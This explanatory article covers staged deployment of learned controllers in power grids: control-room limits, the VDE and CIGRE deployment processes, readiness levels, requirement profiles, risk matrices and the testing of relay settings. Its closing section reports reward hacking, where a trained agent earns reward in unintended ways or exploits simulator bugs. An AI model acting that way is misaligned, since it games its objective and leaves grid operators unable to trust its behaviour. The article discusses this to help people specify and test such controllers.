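# Staged deployment of learned controllers in power systems

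## What is a learned controller, and why is it not simply switched on?

A learned controller is software that chooses control actions by a rule learned from data or in simulation, rather than one written by an engineer. In an electric power system, it might decide which line to switch off, how to rearrange a substation or which power station should produce less. Researchers and grid operators (the companies that run transmission and distribution networks) have built several that do well in simulators. The usual proposal is to move them onto the live grid in stages, for reasons that have as much to do with the grid as with the software. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Netzleittechnik* (Stiasny, Mirz and colleagues, 2025), from a task force of the VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, describes a process that starts with testable requirements, followed by development, testing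 and monitored operation.

### What a control room does

Electricity spreads over all the lines between power stations and towns, with more flowing where resistance is lower. Control room operators can shift this pattern slightly, but they cannot send power from a particular station to a particular town. They monitor the flow through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects measurements from the substations and sends commands back.

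*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) names three limits that the staff must respect everywhere and at all times. No line may carry more current than its metal can withstand. Voltage must stay between roughly 90 and 110 per cent of its nominal value. Generation must match consumption at every moment, and any imbalance shows up as a change in frequency. The nominal frequency in Europe is 50 Hz, and a deviation of much more than about 2 Hz would probably bring down the entire grid.

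Much of the research on learned controllers concerns the limit on how much current a line can carry. The heat produced in a line rises with the square of the current, so 20 per cent more current means 44 per cent more heat. A hot conductor sags, and if it hangs low enough the current jumps to the ground. Kelly and colleagues attribute the 2003 North American blackout to this. Once a line is out, its power moves to other lines, which may then overload, a process engineers call a cascade.

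Grid operators keep today's flows within their limits and also follow N-1 security, the rule that the grid must stay within limits after the loss of any single element, such as a line or a generator. Suppose two identical parallel lines can each carry 100 MW, and each is carrying 60 MW. Both are within their limits, but if either fails, the other has to carry 120 MW. The control room must therefore act now, even though a failure today is unlikely.

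The actions available to control-room operators range from cheap to expensive. Operators can switch a line in or out. They can split a substation in two by opening the coupler between its busbars (the heavy conductors its lines connect to), or join the halves again, and either step changes the paths the power can take. They can redispatch, ordering one power station to produce less and another to produce more, which costs money because it overrides what the market had arranged. As a last resort, they cut customers off. *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* (Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the transmission operators TenneT and RTE and from TU Delft, also mentions adjusting the voltage setpoints of generators.

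Power grid operators search for the right action largely by hand, according to *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, a 2020 paper by Marot, Rozier and colleagues at RTE in France. Guided mainly by experience, they explore possible solutions and then check the one they favour in a simulation tool. They plan with forecasts in five-minute steps over a few hours. They have to plan some actions early, because switching a line is quick but starting up a power station can take hours.

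### Why relays do not wait for the control room

A short circuit leaves no time for any of that. When lightning strikes a line or a piece of equipment breaks down, a very large current flows at once, and a separate layer of automatic devices deals with it. *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010), from NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, explains that a protective relay measures current and voltage and, when it detects a fault, signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the faulty element. *Best Protection Practices for HV and EHV AC-Transmission Systems* (2018), from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, gives the usual time limit for this at the highest voltages as under 150 milliseconds, including the time the breaker needs to put out the electric arc. If it takes longer, the current may destroy equipment, or power stations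 near the fault may fall out of step with the rest of the grid.

In an ordinary overload, the metal needs time to heat, and according to Kelly and colleagues an overload rarely leads to an instantaneous disconnection. Control room operators usually have some minutes to act. Learned controllers would act in the same period, and they do not replace relays.

Relays can't be relied on to make up for a bad controller, because their job is to protect equipment. If a poor switching decision overloads a line for long enough, the relays correctly disconnect it, which pushes its power onto other lines and can overload them too.

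### How a controller gets its rule

When a line is heading for an overload, the oldest way to choose an action is to follow a hand-written rule, such as "if line A passes 95 per cent, open the coupler at substation B". Anyone can read such a rule and see when it applies, but it helps only in cases its writer foresaw.

Optimisation needs less foresight. Engineers describe the grid in equations, state the limits as constraints, and let a solver look for the cheapest action that satisfies them for each new grid state. For switching and generation together, this is a nonlinear problem that mixes on/off decisions with continuous ones, and *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) calls it challenging for conventional techniques. Viebahn and colleagues counted the options in a small part of the Dutch 110 kV grid with seven controllable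 substations. Changing one substation gives about 200 possible layouts, changing two about 15,000, and changing three about 600,000. At one second per load-flow calculation (the computation of how power would distribute itself), checking the last set takes about a week, which is too long when a line is overloaded.

A learned controller does most of its computation in advance, during training. Training produces a policy, which is a function that takes the state of the grid as input and returns an action. The policy is usually a neural network. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that training may take a great deal of computing, but the finished network computes actions quickly.

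One way to train the network is imitation. The developers collect grid states and the actions that experienced staff (or a slow but good search program) chose in them, then adjust the network until it makes the same choices. This is fairly safe but rather limited, because a controller that copies past decisions will not discover a switching action that nobody has tried.

Reinforcement learning can. Here the controller acts in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each step, and over very many attempts shifts towards actions that earn more. Formally, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

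$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the grid at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $r$ the reward, and $\gamma$ a number (usually just below 1) that makes later rewards count a little less. The sum over time matters, because an action that relieves a line now may block a better one in an hour.

All the intentions of the designers have to fit into $r$. The 2021 paper on adversarial training, for instance, defines an operating cost for each step,

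$$c(t) = E_{\text{loss}}(t) + \alpha\, E_{\text{redispatch}}(t)$$

in which the first term is lost energy, the second grows with every change in generator output, and $\alpha$ sets the exchange rate between them. A controller could take the negative of this cost as its reward. But nothing in the formula mentions an overload. The paper states the limits on voltage and line flow as separate constraints, and Su and colleagues name this as a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning: it has no effective way of handling constraints, so a controller may break them during training and again in use. An optimiser with no permissible solution reports that there is none. A plain neural network returns an action regardless.

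Real designs often mix the methods. The winners of Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that RTE started, combined expert rules with reinforcement learning, and they simulated candidate actions before using them.

### Why grid operators want one

Solar and wind power have moved generation away from the places where people use it, and power flows now change faster and less predictably. Marot and colleagues add that grid operators build new lines slowly, partly for lack of public acceptance, so the existing ones run closer to their limits. Control-room operators then face more decisions, which depend more on one another, and have less time for each. Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, a German research institute, reports the same problem in distribution grids in *KI-Assistenz für die Netzleitwarte* (2026), its announcement of an assistant for control rooms.

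Topology changes are the cheapest remedy, but Kelly and colleagues call them underexploited, because staff cannot simulate the whole range of them in time and fall back on what has worked before. A simulation of the Dutch grid by Viebahn and colleagues gives an idea of the possible gain. It covered one day in a near future with many more solar parks. With the substations in their standard layout, the lines were heavily overloaded. A greedy program, which picked the best single change at each moment without looking ahead, reduced the overloads but could not remove them. A fairly simple controller trained by reinforcement learning removed them all by changing the layout of two or three substations.

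This result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The test covered one simulated day on a part of the grid chosen to be small, and the comparison was with a program that had no foresight. The evidence for larger benefits is weaker still. Marot and colleagues hope that an assistant could hold the rise in operating costs to a few per cent where it might otherwise double, but nobody had measured this. I consider the need well established and the size of the benefit uncertain.

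### Advice or action

The harm a poor controller can do depends on how its output is used. In open-loop use, the controller cannot act on the grid without a person's approval. It may run in shadow operation, where it receives live data and the grid operator only records its output, or in advisory operation, where it proposes actions and a control-room operator decides on each. In closed-loop operation, its actions reach the grid without individual approval.

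Power systems already use closed-loop control. NERC describes control systems that automatically hold voltages and line loadings within set limits. Engineers can read the rule a conventional device follows, but they can seldom do this with a neural network. Stiasny and colleagues therefore consider AI most suitable as a decision aid outside a closed control loop, and want qualified staff to make the final decision.

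A controller that only gives advice can still be harmful. Marot and colleagues warn that staff may come to rely on persuasive recommendations and lose their own skill. If a control-room operator approves every recommendation, the controller is effectively acting without human review.

### Why in stages

The most obvious reason not to simply switch on a learned controller is that a mistake on a power grid can have severe consequences. On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the disconnection of generators. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal 5,900 MW, and that restoration took 16 and 12 hours respectively. The cascade took about 90 seconds. A supervisor who needs two minutes to recognise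 a bad action may be too late to stop it, so operators need much of the evidence that a controller is sound before they give it any authority to act.

That evidence is hard to gather because reinforcement learning involves learning from mistakes, and no grid operator can let software make them on a network that supplies a country. Viebahn and colleagues note that no one can take the grid out of service for a test or rebuild it in a laboratory either. Su and colleagues found real-world training mainly in low-risk settings, such as managing energy use in buildings. Evidence about grid controllers therefore has to come from simulators and historical records.

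Grid operators work to avoid dangerous states, so the records from years of good operation contain plenty of data about normal conditions and very little about the minutes before a collapse. Developers can simulate the missing states, but a simulator is least trustworthy where nobody has been able to compare it with reality.

This leads to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a controller meets in operation and those it saw in training and testing. Some shift is present from the first day because the simulator never matches the grid exactly, and more appears later as new solar parks and lines change the flows. In the process that Stiasny and colleagues propose, the developers freeze the model once it has passed its tests. This has the advantage that the controller in operation is the same one that people tested, but it will not adapt when the grid changes, so somebody has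 to notice those changes.

A good average test score is also not enough to justify switching a controller on. Suppose controller A saves 10 units of cost in each of 1,000 scenarios, while controller B saves 12 units in 999 of them and loses 1,000 units in the last. B has the better average, 10.99 against 10. Over the worst one per cent of scenarios, however, A still gains 10 units on average and B loses about 89. Viebahn and colleagues argue for looking at the full distribution of results, and mention conditional value at risk, a measure that averages only the outcomes in the bad tail. They also reported that even the winning competition entries failed in over 30 per cent of the test scenarios, though that was in 2022 and is weak evidence about today's controllers.

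A power-flow calculation can check every proposed action and block those that break a limit. This safeguard is simpler than staged deployment, takes little computation and catches many errors, but it is not enough by itself. The grid model it relies on may be wrong, and an action that passes a check of present conditions can still leave the control room without good options an hour later. A steady-state calculation would also miss oscillations like those in the Iberian case.

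A better objection is that stages take time and money while the congestion continues. Stiasny and colleagues take this seriously and warn that paperwork could cancel out the benefit. They point out that grid operators have introduced new decision tools before, such as optimisation, and can introduce AI in much the same way. They advise starting where staff can easily verify the output or where an error would do little damage. They consider a wrong action that cuts off a small low-voltage area about as bad as an excavator hitting a cable, provided that the grid operator can restore supply within a limited time.

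## What are the stages, and where do they come from?

The process in the VDE study has four steps that would be familiar to an engineer who has never worked with neural networks: requirements, development, testing and operation.

Stiasny and colleagues chose to set out a procedure rather than define trustworthy AI, because terms such as "transparency" and "explainability" are imprecise and depend heavily on context. They hope that anyone who has followed the procedure will have grounds to trust the result, whatever learning method it uses. They also want the procedure to be repeatable, so that AI in grid control can move beyond pilot projects.

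### Four steps in the VDE study

The first step produces a requirement profile, which is a testable specification. It has to name the metric, as well as the data and physical models that testers will use to measure it, so "the controller should be accurate" is not enough. Most tests of AI models are statistical, so the profile must cover both how likely an error is and how much damage it would do. Writing one therefore amounts to a risk assessment for the intended use. Developers can't do this alone because they rarely know the consequences of a wrong switching action in a control room, and the study recommends involving future users from the start.

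In the second step, the developers collect data, train the model and use a validation run to choose settings such as its size. They can build a conventional model instead, because the profile doesn't prescribe a method. Some training techniques make a model more robust or keep its outputs closer to the laws of physics. If safe operation depends on such a property, Stiasny and colleagues want it included in the profile, since otherwise nobody would test for it. They also think that tools that reveal what a network has learned help the developers but don't replace a test.

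The third step compares the finished model with the profile. A model that meets every criterion may go into operation. If it fails, the team can improve the model or revise the profile. Revising the profile is a loophole, because a team with a deadline could lower the criteria until its model passes. The study permits a revision only if the revised profile remains consistent with the risk assessment. This is the right rule, but the study doesn't specify who enforces it. Once the model has passed, the developers freeze it.

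During operation, staff regularly check that the model still works and that the profile still fits the grid. If the profile describes conditions that no longer exist, the grid operator must decide whether to keep using the model. A fallback, either the conventional method or a manual procedure, must be ready to take over if the operator stops using the model.

Staff also record anything odd that the model does, and the team uses these records to revise the requirement profile, where the process began. Suppose a controller makes a bad switching decision whenever a particular solar park drops out. The team should first add the loss of that park to the requirement profile, and then test both the old model and any new one against it. Stiasny and colleagues consider it insufficient to just add the case to the training data and retrain, because the unchanged test could miss the same failure in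 the next model.

### Three stages in the CIGRE paper

*Towards Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Grid Control* (Vogt, Brosinsky and colleagues, 2026) took the idea to CIGRE, the international association for large electric systems. Ten of its thirteen authors had also worked on the VDE study. The paper now uses three stages: requirement specifications, offline development and supervised online operation. It also develops criteria that allow or prohibit moving from each stage to the next.

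The open summary doesn't explain how four steps became three. The three-step version presumably merges development and checking, since both happen away from the live grid, and renames operation to emphasize the supervision.

The criteria are the more important change. The VDE study has one explicit gate, the model check. Three stages have two transitions, so there should now also be a gate between writing the requirements and starting development. That gate could stop a project with a vague requirements profile before anyone has spent months on training. This would be an improvement because Stiasny and colleagues consider the profile the hardest part of the process, and they warn that an incomplete one leads to claims nobody can verify or refute.

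A grid operator can learn from the public documents that a transition between stages needs a measurable condition, but not what the threshold should be. The open summary of the CIGRE paper contains neither the criteria nor any threshold, and CIGRE sells the full paper for 30 euros.

The last stage in the summary is supervised operation. The summary doesn't mention the further stage, with its own entry conditions, that a controller would need before acting without approval. This fits the VDE study, in which qualified staff keep the final decision.

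### What the process borrows

The VDE study describes its process as very similar to three established ones: technical safety management (known in Germany as TSM), the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, and the V-model for software in ISO 26262-6. VDE's press release, *Better management of complexity in the power grid with AI* (2025), goes slightly further and says the new model is based on them. Neither document matches individual steps to individual clauses, so any account of which step came from which scheme is partly a guess from the purpose of each scheme.

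TSM is a review scheme that examines whether a German utility has the organisation, qualified staff and written procedures to run its network safely. The likely parallel is with Stiasny and colleagues' attention to responsibilities and training, and their remark that AI projects are often organisational development projects.

ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security as a continuing task. An organisation assesses its risks, chooses countermeasures, audits whether they work, corrects them and begins again. The monitoring step in staged deployment and the return to the requirements follow the same cycle.

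The stages most closely resemble the V-model in Part 6 of ISO 26262, the part of the road-vehicle functional-safety standard that covers software. Engineers work down the left arm of the V from requirements through design to code, then up the right arm, testing single units, then their combination, and finally the whole against the original requirements. Each test on the right is paired with a specification on the left, as the model check is with the requirement profile.

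The V-model suits neural networks less well than conventional software, though. In conventional software, an engineer can usually trace a requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it and test those lines separately. A trained network has no such lines, because its behaviour comes from many parameters at once. This leaves little to test at the lower levels of the V, so the test at the top has to catch most of the errors. The resemblance is therefore a good reason to expect that grid operators can run the process, but a weaker reason to expect that it will catch a neural network's errors as reliably as the V-model catches ordinary software bugs.

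### Two other routes from research to the control room

Researchers had proposed staged routes for grid software before the VDE did. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (Cremer, Kelly et al., 2024) begins with a survey of about 110 experts, roughly half of them from system operators and utilities. Half of the respondents reported scattered interest from several departments, with isolated prototypes and no common plan. Forty per cent found it difficult to fit new tools into old systems.

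One set of stages comes from technology readiness levels, a scale that NASA popularized for grading how mature a technology is. Alexander Lavin and colleagues adapted it to machine learning in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021), with levels from 0 (brainstorming) to 9 (deployment). A system's level is that of its least mature part, so if a controller at level 7 depends on a data feed at level 4, the whole system is at level 4. This rule is useful in control rooms, where the model may be finished long before the data connection is.

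In the version by Cremer and colleagues, research centres take an idea through levels 1 and 2, and a vendor or a consortium builds a working prototype in levels 3 to 5. Levels 6 to 9 cover testing, certification and integration, either in a grid operator's own facilities or in shared ones that spread the cost. Projects may also return to an earlier level, which Cremer and colleagues call a switchback. A team goes back from level 4 to level 2 if the model performs poorly and the problem needs reformulating. A review gate at level 7 can send a component back to level 4, for instance if it performs worse in production than in development. Cremer and colleagues discourage planned returns from level 9 to level 4 because such returns slow everything down.

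The roadmap gives no numerical thresholds for the gates and doesn't settle who reviews projects at them. The scheme it builds on is slightly more specific about reviewers. Its working groups change as the project matures, and in an earlier version, *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (2020), the head of the research team is the only reviewer at level 0. That is harmless while the project is still a brainstorm, but at level 8 a reviewer who also built the system would have a stake in the decision.

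Viebahn and colleagues, writing in 2022 for TenneT, RTE and TU Delft, worried less about unsafe tools being deployed than about good ones stalling before deployment. They describe the usual path as research, development and deployment, each led by different people. Small research teams work on benchmark grids without direct help from control-room experts. An external company then often develops a product using realistic grid models and historical data. Finally, the grid operator or the supplier of its control system installs the product in the training simulator and the live control system. At each handover, the group passes on little of its data, code or tests.

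As a remedy, the paper proposes a cycle in which all three groups share these resources and repeat the phases quickly. Grid operators have to take responsibility for the testing environment because only they can observe the real system and report back from it. The paper doesn't set formal criteria for moving from one phase to the next.

| Proposal | Stages | What can block a move forward | Who decides |
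|---|---|---|---|
| Stiasny and colleagues | Requirement profile, development, check, operation | Any unmet criterion in the profile | Developers and users help write the profile; nobody in particular signs off the check |
| Vogt and colleagues | Requirement specifications, offline development, supervised online operation | Criteria at each transition, absent from the open summary | Not stated in the open summary |
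| Cremer and colleagues | Readiness levels 0 to 9 | Review gates, without numerical thresholds | Not specified |
| Viebahn and colleagues | Research, development and deployment as a cycle | No formal gate | Grid operators are responsible for the testing environment |

The proposals are mostly compatible, but they disagree on whether the tests may change. Viebahn and colleagues want the scenarios and validation criteria to be refined continually, back and forth between research and deployment, whereas the VDE process fixes them first. A good argument for refinement is that nobody foresees every relevant grid state at the start. But if developers see the results while the criteria are still changing, the test will gradually come to suit the product. Cremer and colleagues recommend separating evaluation from model development for this reason. A workable compromise would be to let the criteria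 change only between rounds of testing.

A high readiness level also doesn't settle whether a grid operator should install something. In *Special Report for SC D2*, CIGRE's reporters for the 2026 session, Villasanti, Hong and colleagues (2026), asked participants how utilities can tell which AI tools are ready when technical maturity isn't enough. They named data, workflow, governance and the regulator's acceptance as further conditions. One paper they summarise, from Jordan, scores planning tools by combining readiness levels with a profile of requirements, and identifies explainable diagnostics as one of the quick wins. Such scoring is a sensible way to rank projects, but it is less suited to a safety decision if a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another, because a requirement profile has to be met in full.

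### The worked case: protection settings

Both German publications illustrate the process with protection relays. A relay follows a fixed rule, but engineers choose its settings, such as the current at which it reacts and how long it waits. These settings depend on the rest of the grid. New solar and wind plants change the fault currents, and according to Stiasny and colleagues, there aren't enough protection engineers to keep checking and adjusting all the settings.

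The relay settings must also be coordinated. When a fault occurs, the nearest relay should disconnect it, and the relay behind it should wait and act only if the first one fails. This arrangement, called selectivity, keeps the outage small, but any added delay lets the fault current flow longer if the backup is needed.

Engineers can calculate settings one relay at a time or optimise them all together. *Fast Searching of Extreme Operating Conditions for Relay Protection Setting Calculation* (2025) notes that optimising them together may perform better overall but tends to take unacceptably long to compute on large systems. People therefore use search methods that find good solutions without trying every possibility.

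The VDE study uses particle swarm optimisation. Each "particle" is one complete set of settings for all the relays, written as a list of numbers $x_i$. The program scores every particle and then moves it, in the standard form of the method, by

$$v_i \leftarrow w v_i + c_1 r_1 (p_i - x_i) + c_2 r_2 (g - x_i), \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the particle's current step, $p_i$ the best settings it has found so far, and $g$ the best that any particle has found. The weights $w$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed, while $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, redrawn at each update. Each particle therefore keeps some of its previous direction while being pulled towards its own best settings and the swarm's. After many rounds the particles tend to gather around a good solution, though not necessarily the best one.

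Stiasny and colleagues count this as both AI and a search heuristic. It isn't a learned controller, because nothing is trained on data and the result is a list of numbers rather than a rule for responding to new situations.

The design process uses random numbers, so two runs may return different settings. As a safeguard, protection engineers apply a test they already use, simulating faults throughout the grid and checking that the right relays trip. Experts decide beforehand which simulations and grid model are meaningful enough, so the test doesn't depend on how the settings were produced. If the proposed settings meet every requirement and also improve the protection, engineers can load them into the relays. The settings then stay fixed, and no further learning takes place. When grid conditions change, the requirements must change too, and the engineers test again.

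An invented example with two relays shows how the test works. Relay B sits at the substation, and relay A sits further along the same line. For a fault beyond A, the search proposes a delay of 0.10 seconds for A and 0.35 seconds for B. The requirement profile demands a margin of at least 0.30 seconds, so that A's breaker has time to interrupt the current before B reacts. The proposal leaves only

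$$0.35 - 0.10 = 0.25 \text{ seconds}$$

and fails. If engineers loaded it anyway, B might trip as well, and the customers between the two relays would lose power for no good reason. A second proposal of 0.10 and 0.40 seconds leaves exactly 0.30 and passes.

The first proposal has the shorter total delay, 0.45 seconds against 0.50. Total operating time is a common objective in this kind of optimisation, and a search that minimised only that would have chosen the settings that fail. Either the score must penalise a margin that is too small or a separate test must reject it, and preferably both. The test can't catch errors in the grid model, however. If A's breaker is old and slower than the model assumes, the second proposal may still fail on the line after passing on the computer.

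So the choice of simulated faults matters a great deal. *A Probabilistic Approach to Adaptive Protection in the Smart Grid* (2023) describes one way to produce them, which is to draw situations at random, varying the grid's layout, the generators in service, and the fault's type, electrical resistance and distance from the relay. Testing on such a set is much more informative than testing on a few textbook faults, provided that the probabilities used to draw it are realistic.

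### Why this case is easy

According to the VDE study, the choice of AI method in the protection case is almost arbitrary, as long as somebody can check the resulting values. Relay settings can be checked because they are a list of numbers that stays the same until the next revision. Engineers can take hours or days to test them, and they test exactly what they will later load. The relay then acts without anyone's approval, but it follows a conventional rule that people can read.

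A learned controller in a closed loop doesn't meet the condition in the same way. Developers freeze its parameters too, but the frozen function still returns a new action for every new grid state. They can test it on many states but have to trust it on the rest. A grid with 50 lines, each either in or out of service, has $2^{50}$ combinations, or about $10^{15}$. Checking each one once, at a million per second, would take about 36 years, even with load and weather held fixed. The controller's actions also affect which states come next, so an error can lead to states that the tests never covered.

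The relay case carries over to some advisory tools. If a controller proposes a switching action and there are a few minutes to decide, a power-flow calculation can check the proposal before a control-room operator accepts it. It is harder to check whether the action will still look wise in two hours. When a decision is needed within milliseconds, even the simple check may take too long. Researchers on the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg project *Coordinated power system protection using machine learning (Netzschutz-KI)* are studying learned protection agents that work directly on voltage and current measurements. Nobody can review each of these agents' outputs in advance, so the evidence would have to be about the agent itself.

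The case also barely tests the last stage. Settings that have passed their test need monitoring for changes in the grid, but they produce no stream of decisions for staff to supervise. A grid operator can therefore learn little from the case about how long a controller should run under supervision, or how many bad proposals are too many. The case illustrates the process well, and it follows the authors' advice to begin with an application that teaches a company how the process works, even if another would bring a larger benefit. But it is very weak evidence that the process can make closed-loop control safe.

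### The open question in 2026

The VDE itself treats the proposed process as unsettled. Its *Call for Experts* (2026) invites people to join a new committee on AI in electrical systems, with a first meeting planned for 16 September 2026. One reason it gives for setting up the committee is that someone still has to examine how well the process has worked in practice and where it needs adjusting. It adds that systematic assessments of risk, cost and benefit are missing, especially for long-term costs.

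The committee's planned work addresses several of the gaps in the 2025 study. The committee plans to derive test criteria, specify standard training scenarios and develop common test environments. It will also consider repeated tests and plausibility checks for systems that continue to learn in operation. The original process excludes these systems because it freezes the model. The committee also plans to examine who is responsible when a system relies on AI, and which decisions people can delegate to AI.

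## What must be specified before development starts?

A grid operator that orders a learned controller first has to write a testable requirement profile. A profile is testable if two people who disagree about a controller can run the same test and get the same verdict.

Take an invented controller that proposes voltage set-points for a 110 kV region. A voltage set-point is a target that generators and transformers then hold automatically. A manager might ask that the proposals be "safe at least 99.9 per cent of the time", which sounds precise. Suppose that the controller makes an unsafe proposal in 1 of 2,000 calm grid states and in 1 of 50 stormy ones. If storms make up 1 per cent of the test set, the rate of unsafe proposals is

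$$0.99 \times \frac{1}{2000} + 0.01 \times \frac{1}{50} \approx 0.0007$$

or 0.7 in 1,000, and the controller passes. If storms make up 5 per cent, the rate is about 1.5 in 1,000 and the same controller fails. The supplier can honestly report a pass and the grid operator a failure. More testing won't settle the argument, because nobody agreed on the share of storms.

Stiasny and colleagues consider the profile the hardest step. Vague criteria leave the people who judge the results open to bias, and they warn that the resulting distrust will spread from the AI to the entire system built on those requirements. This is the judgement of 18 authors from industry and research, who offer no measurements to support it. It is still persuasive, because developers can borrow a training method from elsewhere but only the grid operator can decide how many bad set-points it can tolerate.

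There is also no common test to copy. *Test And Validation Framework For Grid Data Analytics* (2026) calls for a uniform framework that suppliers and users would both accept. The European project GridData is designing one for tasks such as congestion forecasting, but it started only in June 2025.

### Where the controller may act

The operating domain is the range of grid states, topologies and disturbances for which the grid operator specifies and tests the controller. In mathematical form, each input $x$ gets a lower and an upper bound,

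$$\underline{x} \le x \le \overline{x}$$

as in Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022), in *Closing the Loop*, an earlier paper on trustworthy machine learning for power systems. The inputs might include total load, solar output and the voltage of the neighbouring grid. The domain also needs a list of the lines that may be out of service.

Stiasny and colleagues want future users to decide whether the domain includes its edges. The edges matter because the grid is closest to its limits there and there are the fewest historical records. If the profile allows loads up to 900 MW but the test data stop at 800 MW, the grid operator has approved a larger domain than it has tested.

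Nobody can test every state in the domain, so the grid operator has to decide where to concentrate tests. *Closing the Loop* favours the region near a stability boundary, where a small change in the inputs can turn a secure state into an insecure one.

A domain can also restrict when the controller runs. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes a simulated system that calls the learned agent only when line loadings indicate a hazard, and otherwise leaves the grid alone. A computer can enforce a written limit of this kind. Because the agent makes all its decisions when the grid is strained, testing it on ordinary days would provide almost no evidence of how well it performs.

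### What counts as good enough

The AI4REALNET research project defined 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios for evaluating AI in networks such as power grids and railways, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results. A list like this is useful for choosing what to measure, but an indicator becomes a requirement only when somebody sets a threshold for it.

Idaho National Laboratory's *AI Readiness Framework Assessment Tool* asks utilities whether they have set the thresholds that will decide if a project moves forward, on the grounds that clear criteria prevent endless pilots. It also asks for a baseline, a measurement of how well the present method works. The workbook behind the tool, *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), cites industry data indicating that 95 per cent of organisations see little or no measurable return on AI.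 A utility would need a baseline to tell whether it was one of them. Where a conventional method already does the job, Stiasny and colleagues suggest using it as the benchmark.

The threshold means little unless the test data are also specified. *Closing the Loop* explains that a test score gives a valid expectation of performance only if the test set has the same statistics as real operation. Under distribution shift, a high score leads people to trust the model too much. The profile should therefore specify where the test data come from and how often each kind of situation occurs in them. It should also prohibit developers from training on the test data.

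Testers will judge most proposals with a physical model, usually a power-flow calculation, which has its own errors. Suppose the upper limit is 115.5 kV and the model is off by 0.5 kV. A set-point that passes the test at 115.3 kV may then produce 115.8 kV on the line, which is over the limit. To account for this, the grid operator can state the largest model error it will accept and add that error to every result.

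### What the controller needs, and who can stop it

Live measurements need requirements too. The German Aerospace Center (DLR), on its project page *Artificial intelligence for the safe and secure control of critical power grids*, calls for guaranteed quality and reliability of input and output data at all times. That aim is sensible, but testing it requires numbers, such as the maximum age of a measurement and the share of measurements that may be missing. In *Machine Learning for Power Grid Control*, Gräser, Ramirez Agudelo and Karl (2026) describe a framework that covers data quality from training to use, since bad data can do damage at either stage.

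The specification should state how much input error a controller must withstand, because even small errors can push the grid outside its safe range. In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) changed the demand and renewable generation values that a trained voltage controller received by no more than 5 per cent. The controller's outputs then pushed the grid outside its safe range by more than three times as much as under a model-based controller. The researchers chose the errors to do harm, so ordinary noise would usually have less effect. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) shows how to measure a controller's tolerance of input errors by disturbing what it receives in a simulator while leaving the simulated grid itself unchanged.

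The profile should set a maximum response time, because responses that average two seconds can include an occasional answer that takes a minute. These slow answers may come in the complicated states where staff need them most. The profile should also define when timing starts and name the computer on which the test runs.

If the controller's answer is late or its inputs are bad, the fallback takes over. *Assured autonomy* (2025) treats monitoring and fallback as part of the design in power grids. The fallback should be settled before development because a manual procedure is unreliable if nobody has practised it for two years. The grid operator has to plan how to keep the procedure in practice, and can test it with a drill.

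Finally, the profile should name the role that decides on each proposal and the role that can switch the controller off. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a control-room tool that offers a transmission operator's staff a set of plans for relieving congestion. With a tool like this, staff approve a plan by choosing it. Stopping a controller should require less authority than starting it, because a needless stop usually costs some money, while a late one could leave a region without power.

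### Sorting uses by risk

How strict the thresholds should be depends on the consequences of an error. Stiasny and colleagues place possible uses in a risk matrix according to how serious the consequences of a wrong or inaccurate output would be and how well people can check the output. They consider a use suitable if the consequences would be minor or people can check the output well. They rate anomaly detection as low risk, and the risks they describe for the other uses below suggest where those belong in the matrix.

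| Use | If the output is wrong | Checking the output | Place on the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection in measurements | Staff miss an early warning or chase a false one, while the relays still work | Staff can inspect the equipment after an alarm, but a missed fault raises none | Low consequence, partly checkable |
| Load and generation forecast | The grid operator misjudges the coming grid state, and balancing the difference costs money | Meters reveal the error, but only afterwards | Medium consequence, easy to check in hindsight |
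| Protection settings | Relays may disconnect too much, or act too late | Engineers simulate faults before they load the settings | High consequence, very checkable |
| Chat assistant for control-room staff | Staff may act on an invented rule | Staff have to find and read the source document | Consequence varies, hard to check |

The matrix shows why protection settings are a better candidate than they first appear and a chat assistant is a worse one. But its second axis doesn't distinguish a check made before an action from one made after it. For example, comparing yesterday's forecast with yesterday's meter readings helps a utility choose a better model, but it doesn't change the energy the utility has already bought.

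The study's reasoning is also weak for estimating the state of low-voltage grids from a few measurements. Stiasny and colleagues rate the current risk as low because hardly anybody uses such methods there yet, so there are no established procedures to disrupt. That will change once staff start to rely on the estimates. A use can therefore move on the matrix even if the software stays the same.

Idaho National Laboratory also sorts uses by risk, but its other axis is technology readiness. Its tool then scores a particular project's risk from 1 to 45, using nine categories of consequence that include safety and continuity of service. Readiness helps with budget planning, but the German axis is better for safety decisions because a product can be mature and widely sold even when its individual outputs cannot be checked.

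### Why a reward function is not a specification

A developer who uses reinforcement learning has already written down an objective, the reward, but the grid operator needs another document because training finds whatever earns the reward, including behavior the designers never wanted. This is reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Often the reward formula is wrong, and the agent does exactly what it rewards. In other cases the agent exploits a bug in the simulator.

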